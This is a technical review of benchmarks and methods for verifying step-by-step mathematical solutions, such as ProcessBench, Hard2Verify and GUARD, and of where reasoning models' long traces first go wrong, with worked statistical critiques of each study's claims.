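Testing whether a checker finds wrong steps, rather than steps that models seldom recover from, requires solutions that people have read and marked. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify are two collections of such solutions that have become common tests. ProcessBench, from December 2024, contains mostly short solutions by open models to problems with a known answer. Hard2Verify, from October 2025, contains mostly olympiad proofs by three of that year's leading models.

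### The ProcessBench task

Zheng and colleagues took problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets that reach olympiad level, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. The annotators had doctoral-level mathematics and had passed an exam, but they still hesitated when they did not know how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three experts agreed, which left 3,400, with 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 from each of the other sets.

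A checker receives a problem and a solution and must return the number of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is right. In the paper's example, Qwen2-7B has to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Step 0 gives the cosine's period as 360°, and step 1 subtracts 360 to get cos 208°. Step 2 uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) to get cos 208° = cos(−28°). In fact, cos(180° − θ) is −cos θ. Step 3 correctly turns cos(−28°) into cos 28°, which would give n = 28, but the right answer is 152. The experts marked step 2 as the first error. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model acting as a critic, found the error by trying θ = 30°, where the two sides of the false identity have opposite signs.

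The score combines two accuracies. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker names exactly the labelled step, and c is the share of correct solutions it accepts, then

F1 = 2ac / (a + c)

This F1 score is the harmonic mean of a and c, whereas the usual F1 combines precision and recall. The harmonic mean stays low if either value is low, so a checker that accepts every solution gets zero. On the MATH problems, the critic Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 96.8% of the correct solutions but located only 14.8% of the errors. Its F1 is 25.7, while a plain average would be 55.8.

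### Early errors again

Zheng and colleagues report that a large proportion of first errors fall in steps 0 to 3 on GSM8K and MATH, and in steps 1 to 5 on the two harder sets. A constant hazard, meaning that each step has the same chance of containing the first error if the earlier steps are correct, would produce much the same pattern. On OlympiadBench, solutions average about nine steps and 66% are flawed. A hazard of 11% per step would produce that share of flawed solutions and put about 61% of the first errors in steps 1 to 5. An even spread over nine steps would put 56% there.

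The constant hazard fits less well at the beginning. It makes step 0 the most common place for a first error, but the range for the harder sets starts at step 1. The hazard may be lower in opening steps because they often just restate the problem or recall a standard fact, as in the cosine example. None of these figures is a natural error rate, because the researchers chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers.

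### Right answers with wrong steps

That choice does give a clean count of something else, namely how often experts found a mistake in a solution whose final answer was right:

| Problem set | Solutions with a right answer | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

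The share rose with difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model stood out as especially bad. Experts counted a missing justification as an error only if it affected the solution's validity, so minor flaws in presentation did not inflate the numbers. The numbers may even be too low. Experts disagreed more often about flawed solutions than about correct ones, so the 30% of solutions that the researchers discarded probably included a disproportionate number of flawed ones.

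It is unclear how much of this carries over to current models, because the solvers date from 2024 and wrote short solutions without the long private reasoning that newer models do first. Many of the problems are also no longer hard. Pandit and colleagues note that by 2025 GPT-5 Pro scored over 96.5% on AIME 2024, an American competition exam. So the 51.8% figure shouldn't be quoted as the rate at which today's models reach right answers through faulty reasoning. It still seems likely that a right short answer will remain weaker evidence of sound reasoning on problems near the edge of a model's ability than on easy ones, perhaps because a model can guess the answer from a few small cases without being able to prove it. Harder problems, preferably ones that ask for a proof, are therefore the place to look for current models' mistakes.

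### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each write one solution per problem. After they removed badly formatted solutions, 200 remained, with 1,860 steps in total. More than three quarters of the samples are open-ended, compared with about a tenth in ProcessBench, so knowing the answer is seldom enough to check a solution. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63. The 52 annotators could use software, the internet and language models, so the labels may miss some of the same errors that the models miss.

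Only 42 of the 200 solutions are correct at every step. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions are correct at every step.

According to Pandit and colleagues, models tend to begin well and go off course after a few steps, with most errors in the middle. They base this on counts of wrong labels at each step, which under their rule include steps that inherit a mistake. If every step in a nine-step solution had a 15% chance of introducing the first error when all earlier steps were correct, 15% of solutions would have gone wrong by the first step, 39% by the third and 56% by the fifth. Wrong labels would therefore increase towards the middle even though no step was riskier than another. The count falls at later steps because fewer solutions are that long.

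The totals are weak evidence that the errors come late. If a solution with no errors so far had a constant 15% chance of going wrong at each step, 77% of nine-step solutions would be flawed, close to the actual 79%. If every step after a mistake also counted as wrong, about 52% of all steps would be wrong, but the experts marked only 42%. Either the first errors come somewhat later than a constant chance would predict, or a fair number of later steps do not depend on the mistake.

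### Two meanings of "first error"

Hard2Verify marks every step that builds on a mistake as wrong, while ProcessBench records only the first wrong step. The first step Hard2Verify marks wrong is the one ProcessBench would record, so Hard2Verify's labels convert directly into ProcessBench's format.

The difference in what counts as an error does matter. Hard2Verify fails a step that invokes a theorem without establishing its conditions, or that claims a second case is similar to the first when it is not. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, show how much such standards can affect a score. They had a model write each proof step twice, once in ordinary language and once for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. If Lean rejected a step and a second model judged the fault to be mathematical rather than syntactic, they labelled the ordinary-language step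 and every step after it "incorrect". This method can fail a step that is true but poorly justified.

They then trained two 4-billion-parameter verifiers in the same way, one on these Lean labels and one on the human labels of PRM800K. The PRM800K verifier scored higher on ProcessBench, 83.0 to 74.9. The Lean verifier scored higher on Hard2Verify, 72.8 to 63.1, where they scored verdicts on whole solutions. One explanation is a difference in the standard of justification. Another is that PRM800K's short solutions resemble those in ProcessBench, while the Lean data consist of proofs.

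The Lean labels are also noisy. In a blind audit of 30 steps labelled as unjustified assumptions, the most common class of error, Claude Opus 5 judged 13 to be sound.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, question whether annotators should look for the first error. Long proofs often contain a slip of notation before the flaw that makes the proof fail, and an annotator who stops at the first mistake would mark the slip. Their experts read each proof to the end and separated recoverable errors, which a small correction fixes, from fatal ones, which invalidate the argument. They then recorded the position of the first fatal error, because a checker can correctly locate the first error without identifying why the proof fails.

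### Detecting an error and locating it

ProcessBench's first results had already shown that general models prompted as critics could beat PRMs. Averaged over the four sets, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9, QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and GPT-4o 61.9, while the best PRM tested, which Zheng and colleagues trained themselves on PRM800K, scored 56.5. PRMs' scores also dropped more on the harder problems. The published Math-Shepherd PRM fell from 47.9 on GSM8K to 23.8 on Omni-MATH, while o1-mini fell only from 93.2 to 82.4.

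These differences were larger on Hard2Verify. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 at finding the first error in Hard2Verify's proofs. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 58.0 to 2.5.

The table compares two tasks. The first is judging whole solutions, scored by F1. Rejecting a flawed solution counts as a success, whichever step the checker objects to. The other columns cover the second task, finding the first error, with F1 computed as in ProcessBench.

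| Checker | Whole solution, F1 | Correct solutions accepted | First error named | First error, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 78.6% | 62.7% | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 78.6% | 49.4% | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.4% | 52.5% | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.3 | 52.4% | 39.9% | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 81.0% | 25.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 55.6% | 28.0% | 37.3 |
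| GPT-4.1 | 33.6 | 92.9% | 12.0% | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 97.6% | 1.3% | 2.5 |

GPT-5 scores 20 points lower at naming the first wrong step than at judging whole solutions, but part of the gap comes from the prompts. The whole-solution verdicts came from a prompt that asked for a verdict on every step, while the first-error prompt asked for a single number. When Pandit and colleagues instead took the first rejected step from the step-by-step verdicts, GPT-5 scored 75.7, which narrows its gap to about 14 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8. Some weaker models scored lower this way.

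The gap is far wider for the small open model gpt-oss-20B, which is only six points behind GPT-5 on whole solutions but 24 points behind on finding the first error. This matters for studies that grade only the whole proof, because a checker can reject a flawed proof for a reason unrelated to the flaw.

Some of the difficulty comes from the task rather than the checkers, because human experts also disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. Among the Omni-MATH solutions kept in ProcessBench, the first three experts all agreed on 80% of the correct ones, but they agreed on the location of the first error in only 48% of the flawed ones.

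The PRM score of 37.3 is poor, but it is above chance for naming the first wrong step. A checker that accepted half of all solutions at random and picked a random step in the rest would find the right step in about 5% of flawed solutions and score about 10. Pandit and colleagues treat a score of 50 as random guessing and describe the PRMs as doing significantly worse than that, which is too harsh for this task.

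### Why weak checkers accept nearly everything

The middle columns of the table show that the weakest checkers fail by accepting almost every step, right or wrong. When asked to judge every step, GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the right ones and caught 14% of the wrong ones. From the strongest checkers to the weakest, accuracy on right steps rises towards 100% while accuracy on wrong steps falls towards zero.

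One cause is that the checker isn't good enough at the mathematics. Models that are better at solving such problems tend to be better checkers, and Kong and colleagues measured the same relation in eleven newer models. Skill at writing proofs correlated strongly with rejecting invalid proofs (0.78) but only weakly with the overall verification score (0.21), partly because some strong provers were too harsh on valid proofs.

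But missing knowledge is only part of the problem. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, read the explanations that gpt-oss-120B gave for accepting flawed proofs. In some, the model repeated the faulty inference and approved it. In others, it filled a gap with its own argument and passed the proof as though the author had written that argument. Pandit and colleagues describe similar leniency in another open model, which approved a general claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro had proved for only one input.

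Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, argue that a checker often leans towards a verdict before it writes the check meant to justify it. In one grade-school solution, a step wrongly simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The checker, Qwen3-8B, copied the result and called it correct. Just before the checker wrote its check, the researchers added to its hidden state a direction computed from the difference between earlier rejections and mistaken acceptances. The checker then redid the sum, got x + 59 and rejected the step, so it was evidently able to do the arithmetic. At the best setting, the method cut mistaken acceptances on the MATH problems by a third. However, applying it to every solution also made the checker reject more correct ones.

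### Asking more than once

Taking a majority vote over several checks improves error detection only if the checker is already fairly good. If a checker catches a certain flaw in 30% of independent attempts, the chance that at least five of eight attempts catch it is about 6%, so voting makes the checker more likely to miss the flaw. Zhou and colleagues' results follow this pattern. On ProcessBench, where Qwen3-8B located more than half the errors in a single check, a vote over four checks improved its error detection on all four sets. On Hard2Verify, where the same model with extended reasoning located 18.0% of errors, a vote over eight checks raised this only to 18.8%. The vote mainly made the model better at accepting correct solutions, raising that rate from 78.6% to 92.1%.

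More reasoning in a single check did help. When Pandit and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high, its F1 for judging individual steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6.

Instead of taking a majority vote, one can reject a proof if any attempt rejects it. In the example above, eight attempts would then catch the flaw 94% of the time. But a checker that wrongly rejects a correct proof in 5% of attempts would reject it 34% of the time over eight. Both figures assume that attempts are independent, which real ones are not, and the tradeoff can be better in practice. For a verifier that Kong and colleagues trained on expert annotations, requiring eight acceptances raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%.

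*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) combines this rule with a different way of reading the proof. A model first rewrites the proof as self-contained blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. It then checks one block at a time, assuming that the results the block relies on are correct. In a proof for a 2024 olympiad problem, an earlier lemma had shown that a certain set cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated this as if it meant that all the set's nonzero members had the same sign. With the premise written out next to the argument, the checker caught the error.

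Each block is checked on the assumption that the earlier results are correct, so an objection identifies the block that introduces a mistake, not the blocks that inherit it. With GPT-5.4 mini and eight attempts, this method and plain checking both found around 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify, but the block method raised fewer false alarms. The 90% figure includes inherited errors, so it can't be compared with the first-error scores in the table.

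A checker also does better when it is given a specific proposed error to judge. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) separates the search for possible errors from the judgment of each one. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random wrong case above a random right one) of 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on single proposed errors. The second task is easier partly because something else has already found the suspicious place.

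### Reading ahead

PRMs usually judge a step from the problem and the steps up to that point. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, built one that also uses the steps that follow and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. Without the later steps, their PRM located the first error in 49.2% of cases, put it at the wrong step in 37.6% and missed it in the rest. With them, the share of misplaced errors fell to 15.7%. The researchers attribute this to exploratory steps, some of which look like mistakes until later reasoning builds on them. Access to earlier verdicts had a smaller effect, reducing the share of cases in which the PRM found the first error but then passed steps that depended on it, from 45.1% to 35.5%.

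On ProcessBench, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 74.3 and the 14-billion version 75.8. GenPRM, an existing 7-billion-parameter PRM without these additions, also scored 74.3, so the gain is mainly that a smaller model can reach the same accuracy. Reading ahead adds work to a step-by-step search, because the program must complete a solution before it can score the next step. It also carries a risk found in rollouts. If later steps quietly repair a mistake, a checker that looks for later signs of success may pass the step that made it.

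### Scores in late 2026

Newer models have not raised the ProcessBench record. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four commercial models in October 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.9, Claude Fable 5.1 84.7, Claude Opus 5 84.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 79.8. All are below the 87.9 that o1-mini reached in 2024, though with a different prompt. The small verifier trained on PRM800K scored 83.0, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models probably understand olympiad solutions at least as well as o1-mini did, and scores are probably too close to the benchmark's ceiling to show improvement. Zheng and colleagues expect some inaccurate labels on the hardest problems, and a stricter reader will object to steps that the experts accepted.

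On Hard2Verify, the same four models judged whole solutions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on correct and on flawed solutions) at 86.0, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.5. GPT-5 scored 89.7 on that measure in 2025, again with a different prompt. For identifying the first wrong step, GPT-5's 75.7 is still the highest score in any of these studies. The highest 2026 score among them is 51.1, for a 20-billion-parameter verifier to which Zhou and colleagues applied a selective form of their hidden-state method. They tested only small models, so their result is weak evidence about frontier models.

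AdvancedMathBench measures the gap between detecting an error and locating it more recently. It contains 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, with expert verdicts. Kong and colleagues scored checkers first on the verdict alone, then on whether the stated error and the reasons also matched the experts'. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, fell from 76.0 to 64.9. It rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its stated error and reasons matched the experts' for 55.1%, so in about a quarter of its correct rejections it had not identified the real problem.

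Strong models still often accept invalid proofs on this test. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs, mostly ones with faulty reasoning or incomplete arguments, and rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always for conventional omissions and other minor issues. The test is harder than ordinary use because the researchers selected proofs on which another model gave conflicting verdicts when asked repeatedly.

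### Can smaller models grade proofs?

Naik and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models of 20 to 122 billion parameters on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, averaged over three prompts, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models lagged further, by up to 25 points, in how consistently they gave the same verdict in three runs.

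To test whether the small models could detect the errors, the researchers had Claude Code, a programming agent, write and refine prompts for gpt-oss-120B. Twelve prompts together caught all but three of the errors in 140 flawed proofs, though the strictest single prompt caught only 108. One of the best prompts made use of the model's habit of filling gaps by telling it to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was not trivial. Used alone, these prompts were too strict, rejecting up to 37% of correct proofs. The final method calls the model twelve times with eight different prompts and accepts a proof if it passes at least eight of the calls. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's score on one of the datasets from 75.5% to 85.2%, level with the large models.

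So a small model can often detect that a competition proof is flawed, given enough calls and well-chosen questions. It is less certain that it can locate the error. The datasets don't mark where errors occur, and for the prompt search the researchers used GPT-5 Mini to describe the errors and checked 15 of its 140 descriptions by hand. About 85% of the errors that the other two open models reported with these prompts matched GPT-5 Mini's descriptions. This is encouraging, but Hard2Verify, which uses experts to find the errors, is a harder test.

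### Marks for the parts of a proof

Competition graders award points under a marking scheme, usually from 0 to 7, so they have to decide how much credit to give work that follows an early mistake. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors that matched particular deductions in the scheme. This produced 48 solutions with two expert grades each.

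One problem concerns the digits of n^k written in base 2n. The grading scheme gives a point for an expression for each digit, and other points for what follows from it. If the early work in base 2n is unsound, the later parts may look tidy but have no valid basis, and the researchers made such errors lose points under several criteria. A grader that goes through the scheme line by line and adds up the points can miss this. It would find the later arguments present and locally valid, and give them full marks. Examiners do the same when they give credit for errors carried forward, which is not allowed under Hard2Verify's grading.

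Experts also sometimes disagreed about the size of the penalty. The two graders gave the same mark in 58% of cases and came within one point of each other in 85%. But none of the 20 models that Ospanov and colleagues tested agreed with the graders as closely as the graders agreed with each other.

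## Where long reasoning traces first go wrong

The solutions in ProcessBench are mostly short, but reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, trying approaches, rechecking them and starting again. Having experts label many such traces would be expensive, so studies of where the traces go wrong mostly rely on other models to mark the errors.

### Early onsets in a small reasoning model

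In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, on problems from two American math competitions, the AMC and the AIME. They split each trace at blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro judge every segment, with people checking the quality of the labels. They define a failure onset as an invalid segment directly after a valid one. Over 85% of onsets fell in the first 30% of the trace. Failed traces were much longer than correct ones, and most of the extra text came after the onset. Zhu and colleagues call this an epistemic spiral, in which the model keeps writing plausible paragraphs that are consistent with its mistake.

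In 43.5% of the failed traces, only one segment was invalid, even though so much of the text follows a mistake. This is because a segment counted as invalid only if it introduced an error that kept the model from the right answer. Later segments that reasoned correctly from the mistake could pass, as step 3 of the bakery trace would if judged alone. Under Hard2Verify's rule, many of these later segments would fail.

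The rule also excludes every mistake that the model later corrected, so these data cannot be used to measure how often it recovers. Labellers must judge whether an error prevented the right answer, which is hard to tell from the text of a single failed trace.

To test whether the failures were avoidable, the researchers returned to the last valid segment before each onset and sampled new continuations. For more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer, so the model was still able to solve the problem from that point. As with hard labels from rollouts, this percentage rises with the number of attempts. Fresh attempts from the beginning would presumably rescue some traces too, and without that comparison we can't conclude much about the onset from the 20%. Because the new continuations start before the error, the test measures how often the model can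 avoid an error, not how often it can recover from one.

### Long failures make errors look early

When a failed trace runs long, dividing the position of its first error by the length of the whole trace makes the error seem earlier. Suppose a problem needs 40 segments and the model makes its first error at segment 20. That error is halfway through the trace if the model stops at segment 40, but only 20% of the way through if it continues to segment 100.

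The table shows how this affects the share of onsets in the first 30% of the trace. One column assumes that onsets are spread evenly over the 40 segments, and the other assumes a constant hazard of 3%.

| Length of failed trace | Where the first 30% ends | Onsets before that point, even spread | Onsets before that point, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 segments | segment 12 | 30% | 43% |
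| 60 segments | segment 18 | 45% | 60% |
| 80 segments | segment 24 | 60% | 74% |
| 100 segments | segment 30 | 75% | 85% |

A model that is equally likely to make an error at every segment would produce the 85% figure if its failed traces ran two and a half times as long as the problem required. The figure alone is therefore no evidence that early segments are riskier, though this doesn't prove that the 1.5-billion-parameter model's risk is constant. Testing whether early segments are riskier would require measuring, at each segment numbered from the start, how often the first error occurs among traces with no earlier error, including traces that ended correctly.

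When another model labels the errors, it can also raise a false alarm that looks exactly like an early error that propagates. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes an automatic checker that rejected an early statement that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. The statement is true, but the checker had retrieved a similar claim that was not equivalent. It then flagged a run of 18 steps, most of which depended on the statement only conditionally. Long runs of false alarms are probably uncommon in the data of Zhu and colleagues, where most failed traces had only one or two invalid segments, but a single false alarm at an early segment would be harder to notice.

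*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined 484 errors by four open models on mathematics problems and classed 89% as traps, in which the model justifies an early deviation instead of correcting it. The share was 93% for Qwen3-4B and 80% for GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the four. This supports the idea that later text tends to build on a mistake, but it is weaker evidence of how early the mistake occurs.

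*AbductionBench* (2026) covers a different kind of reasoning, from evidence to the best explanation, and pools traces from eight models. Incorrect traces contained more unresolved contradictions than correct ones from the first steps. This comparison also uses relative positions, but trace length alone cannot explain a difference present at the start. The difference does not show where the first error occurs, because a contradiction may reflect either a hard problem or a mistake.

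### Token entropy and GUARD

Zhu and colleagues also looked for a signal that would reveal an onset while the model was still writing. At each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17 with natural logarithms. If four tokens are equally likely, it is 1.39. The entropy of a segment is the average over its tokens. On average, entropy rose sharply at the segment where a failure began, and invalid segments had higher entropy than valid ones.

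GUARD, the method that the researchers built on these findings, works in four steps:

1. At the start of each new paragraph, it compares the entropy of the next token with the entropies of all earlier tokens in the trace. It intervenes if the new value is above the 90th percentile.
2. It generates three continuations of 200 tokens. One is the model's default, one begins with "Wait," and one begins with "Let me reconsider:".
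3. It keeps the continuation with the lowest average entropy and discards the other two.
4. When less than 20% of the budget of 10,000 tokens remains, it stops branching. If the model is then about to write "Wait", GUARD inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to answer.

Nothing in this procedure checks whether a continuation is right. It picks the one about which the model is least uncertain.

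The results are good. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Model | No intervention | Vote over 4 traces | Reflexion | GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.2% (6,600) | 42.6% (24,400) | 43.8% (9,800) | 45.0% (7,300) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.3% (6,000) | 53.4% (21,800) | 58.2% (8,600) | 59.8% (6,700) |
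| QwQ-32B | 61.8% (6,600) | 63.1% (21,800) | 68.9% (9,300) | 71.3% (7,500) |

Reflexion, in which the model critiques and revises its answer, had an advantage here because it revised only answers that the researchers knew to be wrong.

It is less clear that GUARD works by repairing early errors. Without GUARD's last step, which forces the model to finish, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.0%, only 1.7 points above the model with no intervention. Removing any one of the three continuations lowered the score by 2.7 to 5.5 points, so branching does contribute, but most of the gain depends on the last step. The token limit probably explains much of this. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% without GUARD. Another group, whose work appears below, measured 54.4% for the same model on the same problems, with traces that averaged over 10,000 tokens. Sampling settings also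 differed, but part of GUARD's gain seems to come from getting answers from traces that would otherwise have hit the limit.

The published examples also fit poorly with the idea of an early wrong step. In one, the 7-billion-parameter model has to find the wavelength that a hydrogen atom emits when its electron drops from level 100 to level 99. It correctly computes 4.49 cm but then wrongly rejects this result, writing that it seems impossibly long, and spends the rest of the trace looking for a mistake in its units and constants. GUARD's "Wait," continuation estimates the order of magnitude, confirms the result and answers 4.49 cm.

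In another example, the smallest model sets up the right equations for an AIME triangle problem but abandons them when the coefficients become large. GUARD's continuation, which is presented as a success, makes an arithmetic error while computing the discriminant of a quadratic equation. It calculates 6,084 × 1,269 as 7,718,596, which is 2,000 too low, and so gets a discriminant of 10,892,000. It then rewrites that number, without explanation, as 1,089 × 10,000. This equals 10,890,000, the correct discriminant, and the trace reaches the right answer, 113.

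### How much the first step matters

*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the first step influences the answer more than any other. Its steps are much longer than paragraphs. In most of the experiments, the first step runs until the model first writes "Alternatively", a word that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used about 14 times per problem.

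One study cut each reasoning trace after the first step, made the model answer immediately, and counted the step as correct if the answer was right. It sampled 64 traces for each of 60 AIME problems and excluded problems that the model always or never solved, which left 38 for the 7-billion-parameter model. When the first step was incorrect, final-answer accuracy was 40% lower on average. The drop was 43% on the hardest problems and 33% on the easiest. The correlation between the correctness of the first step and that of the final answer was 0.60.

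But a first step can fail this test without containing a mistake, because the model has not got far enough to answer. The paper's example of an incorrect first step is from a problem about colouring the sides of a 2 × 2 grid of squares. The model correctly counts 12 line segments, considers a few approaches and stops. The paper lists two mistakes. One is the assumption that each square has two shared and two unshared sides, which is true. The other is treating the segments as nodes of a graph, which the paper describes as needlessly abstract. The 40% figure therefore comes from comparing traces that had already found the answer with a mixture of mistaken and unfinished ones. It is unsurprising that early success predicts final success, and the same test at later steps might well give a higher correlation.

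Liao and colleagues compared steps at different positions by measuring how closely the wording of each one resembled the model's final write-up, after removing text that restated the question. In all five models they tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first step was the most similar. This may only mean that the first step often contains a whole attempt at a solution.

In a further experiment, the researchers took the model's correct final write-up, changed the answer by 1 or 10, and gave the altered text back to the model as its first step, followed by the word "Alternatively". For the triangle problem above, the altered text contains the error 100 + 13 = 103.

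| Model | Accuracy after correct text | Accuracy after altered text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 95.4% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 100% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 100% | 78.7% |

This experiment shows that a wrong result near the start of a trace can cause a wrong answer, which the correlation could not show. The larger models mostly recovered. However, the inserted text was a nearly complete solution ending in a wrong answer, so the experiment tests whether the model accepts a finished answer more than it tests how much a first step affects the answer. The researchers also did not insert the same text later in a trace for comparison.

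Liao and colleagues generated 64 openings of 512 tokens for each problem, scored them with a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, and completed only the best 16. A majority vote over those 16 was about as accurate as a vote over 64 complete traces and took less than 30% of the computation. Most of that saving would be possible without scoring the openings, because voting over 16 traces chosen at random lowered accuracy by only about two points. Choosing traces by their openings improved accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points over random choice in the six models. The first 512 tokens therefore contain some information about whether a trace will succeed, but not much. Openings of 256 tokens worked less well.

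### First solutions and later ones

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try another method. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE* (short for "Forest of Errors"), compared the first complete solution in a trace with the ones after it. They set aside the cases in which the first and later solutions were both right. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, the remaining cases divided as follows:

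| First solution | Later solutions | Share of remaining cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 15.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 79.1% |
| Wrong | Right | 5.4% |

Later solutions hurt almost three times as often as they helped. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 21.2% of the remaining cases and from a wrong answer to a right one in 0.9%.

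These percentages overstate the effect on accuracy because they leave out the cases where everything went well. Qwen3-8B got 61.1% of the AIME problems right. If the two measurements describe comparable runs and the later solutions decide the final answer, about 65% of first solutions were right, and stopping there would have raised accuracy by about four percentage points. Under the same assumptions, later solutions replaced about one in ten right first solutions with wrong ones and corrected about one in sixteen wrong first solutions.

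Jiang and colleagues arranged the errors in each solution into trees. One language model marked the errors, and another scored how likely each earlier error was to have led to each later one. A root is an error that no earlier error is likely to have led to. When the researchers corrected only later errors in a tree, the root kept producing new ones. When they corrected the root, new errors appeared more slowly, even if the root had already produced others.

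On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's first solutions had an average of 6.9 trees with 7.1 errors each, compared with 8.1 trees with 8.4 errors each in later solutions. That is roughly 49 errors per first solution, even though the model solves most of the problems. Zhu and colleagues usually found only one or two invalid segments in a whole failed trace. Different models wrote the traces, but most of the gap must come from how errors are defined. Zhu and colleagues count only errors that block the right answer, while most of the errors in the trees must be harmless, repaired or not really errors.

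The researchers also told Qwen3-8B, partway through its reasoning, that it had made an error early on. When told during its first solution, it corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. When told during a later solution, it corrected the error in about 5% of cases. In another 64.2%, it made what the researchers call a fake correction, changing the text but continuing with the faulty reasoning, and in the remaining 31.1% it didn't correct the error at all.

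Jiang and colleagues used these findings to develop a method called RED. It adjusts the model's next-token probabilities at uncertain points in the first solution, and it stops the trace once several prompts for an early answer all produce the same one. Across six models and five benchmarks, RED used 38% to 70% fewer tokens and was 0.3 to 5.6 points more accurate. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, accuracy rose 2.2 points, from 61.1% to 63.3%, which is about half the four-point gain estimated above for stopping after the first solution.

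All three groups found that the early part of a trace helps predict the final answer, and that more text after a bad start seldom helps. They define "early" differently, as the first 30% of a trace, the text before the first "Alternatively", or an entire first solution. None of them measured whether a new mistake is more likely at the beginning than later. The results do suggest that models have trouble recovering from a mistake while it remains in the context. Qwen3-8B repaired about 6% of its wrong first solutions by continuing, while in the study by Zhu and colleagues, new continuations from before the error reached the correct answer for over 20% of the failed traces. This comparison is rough because the models and the number of attempts differ, but *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* also concludes that recovery requires removing the faulty text.

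### When the rejected step is not the cause

Removing the faulty text requires knowing where it begins, which may be earlier than the step a checker rejects. Wang and colleagues, who distinguish an error's origin from its exposure, propose PRO (Progression-aware Reasoning Origin) to trace an exposed error back to its origin. The method needs no training and checks each step in two ways. The incoming check tests whether the step follows from the problem and the accepted steps before it. The outgoing check tests whether the step is a sound basis for the next one.

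Take the bakery trace again, with the checker that reads only for plausibility. Its verdicts might be:

| Step | Incoming check | Outgoing check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The total is 14 × 12 | passes | passes |
| 2. 14 × 12 = 158 | passes | fails, because step 3 ends with a fraction of a roll |
| 3. 158 ÷ 8 = 19.75 rolls per bag | fails | passes automatically, as the last step |

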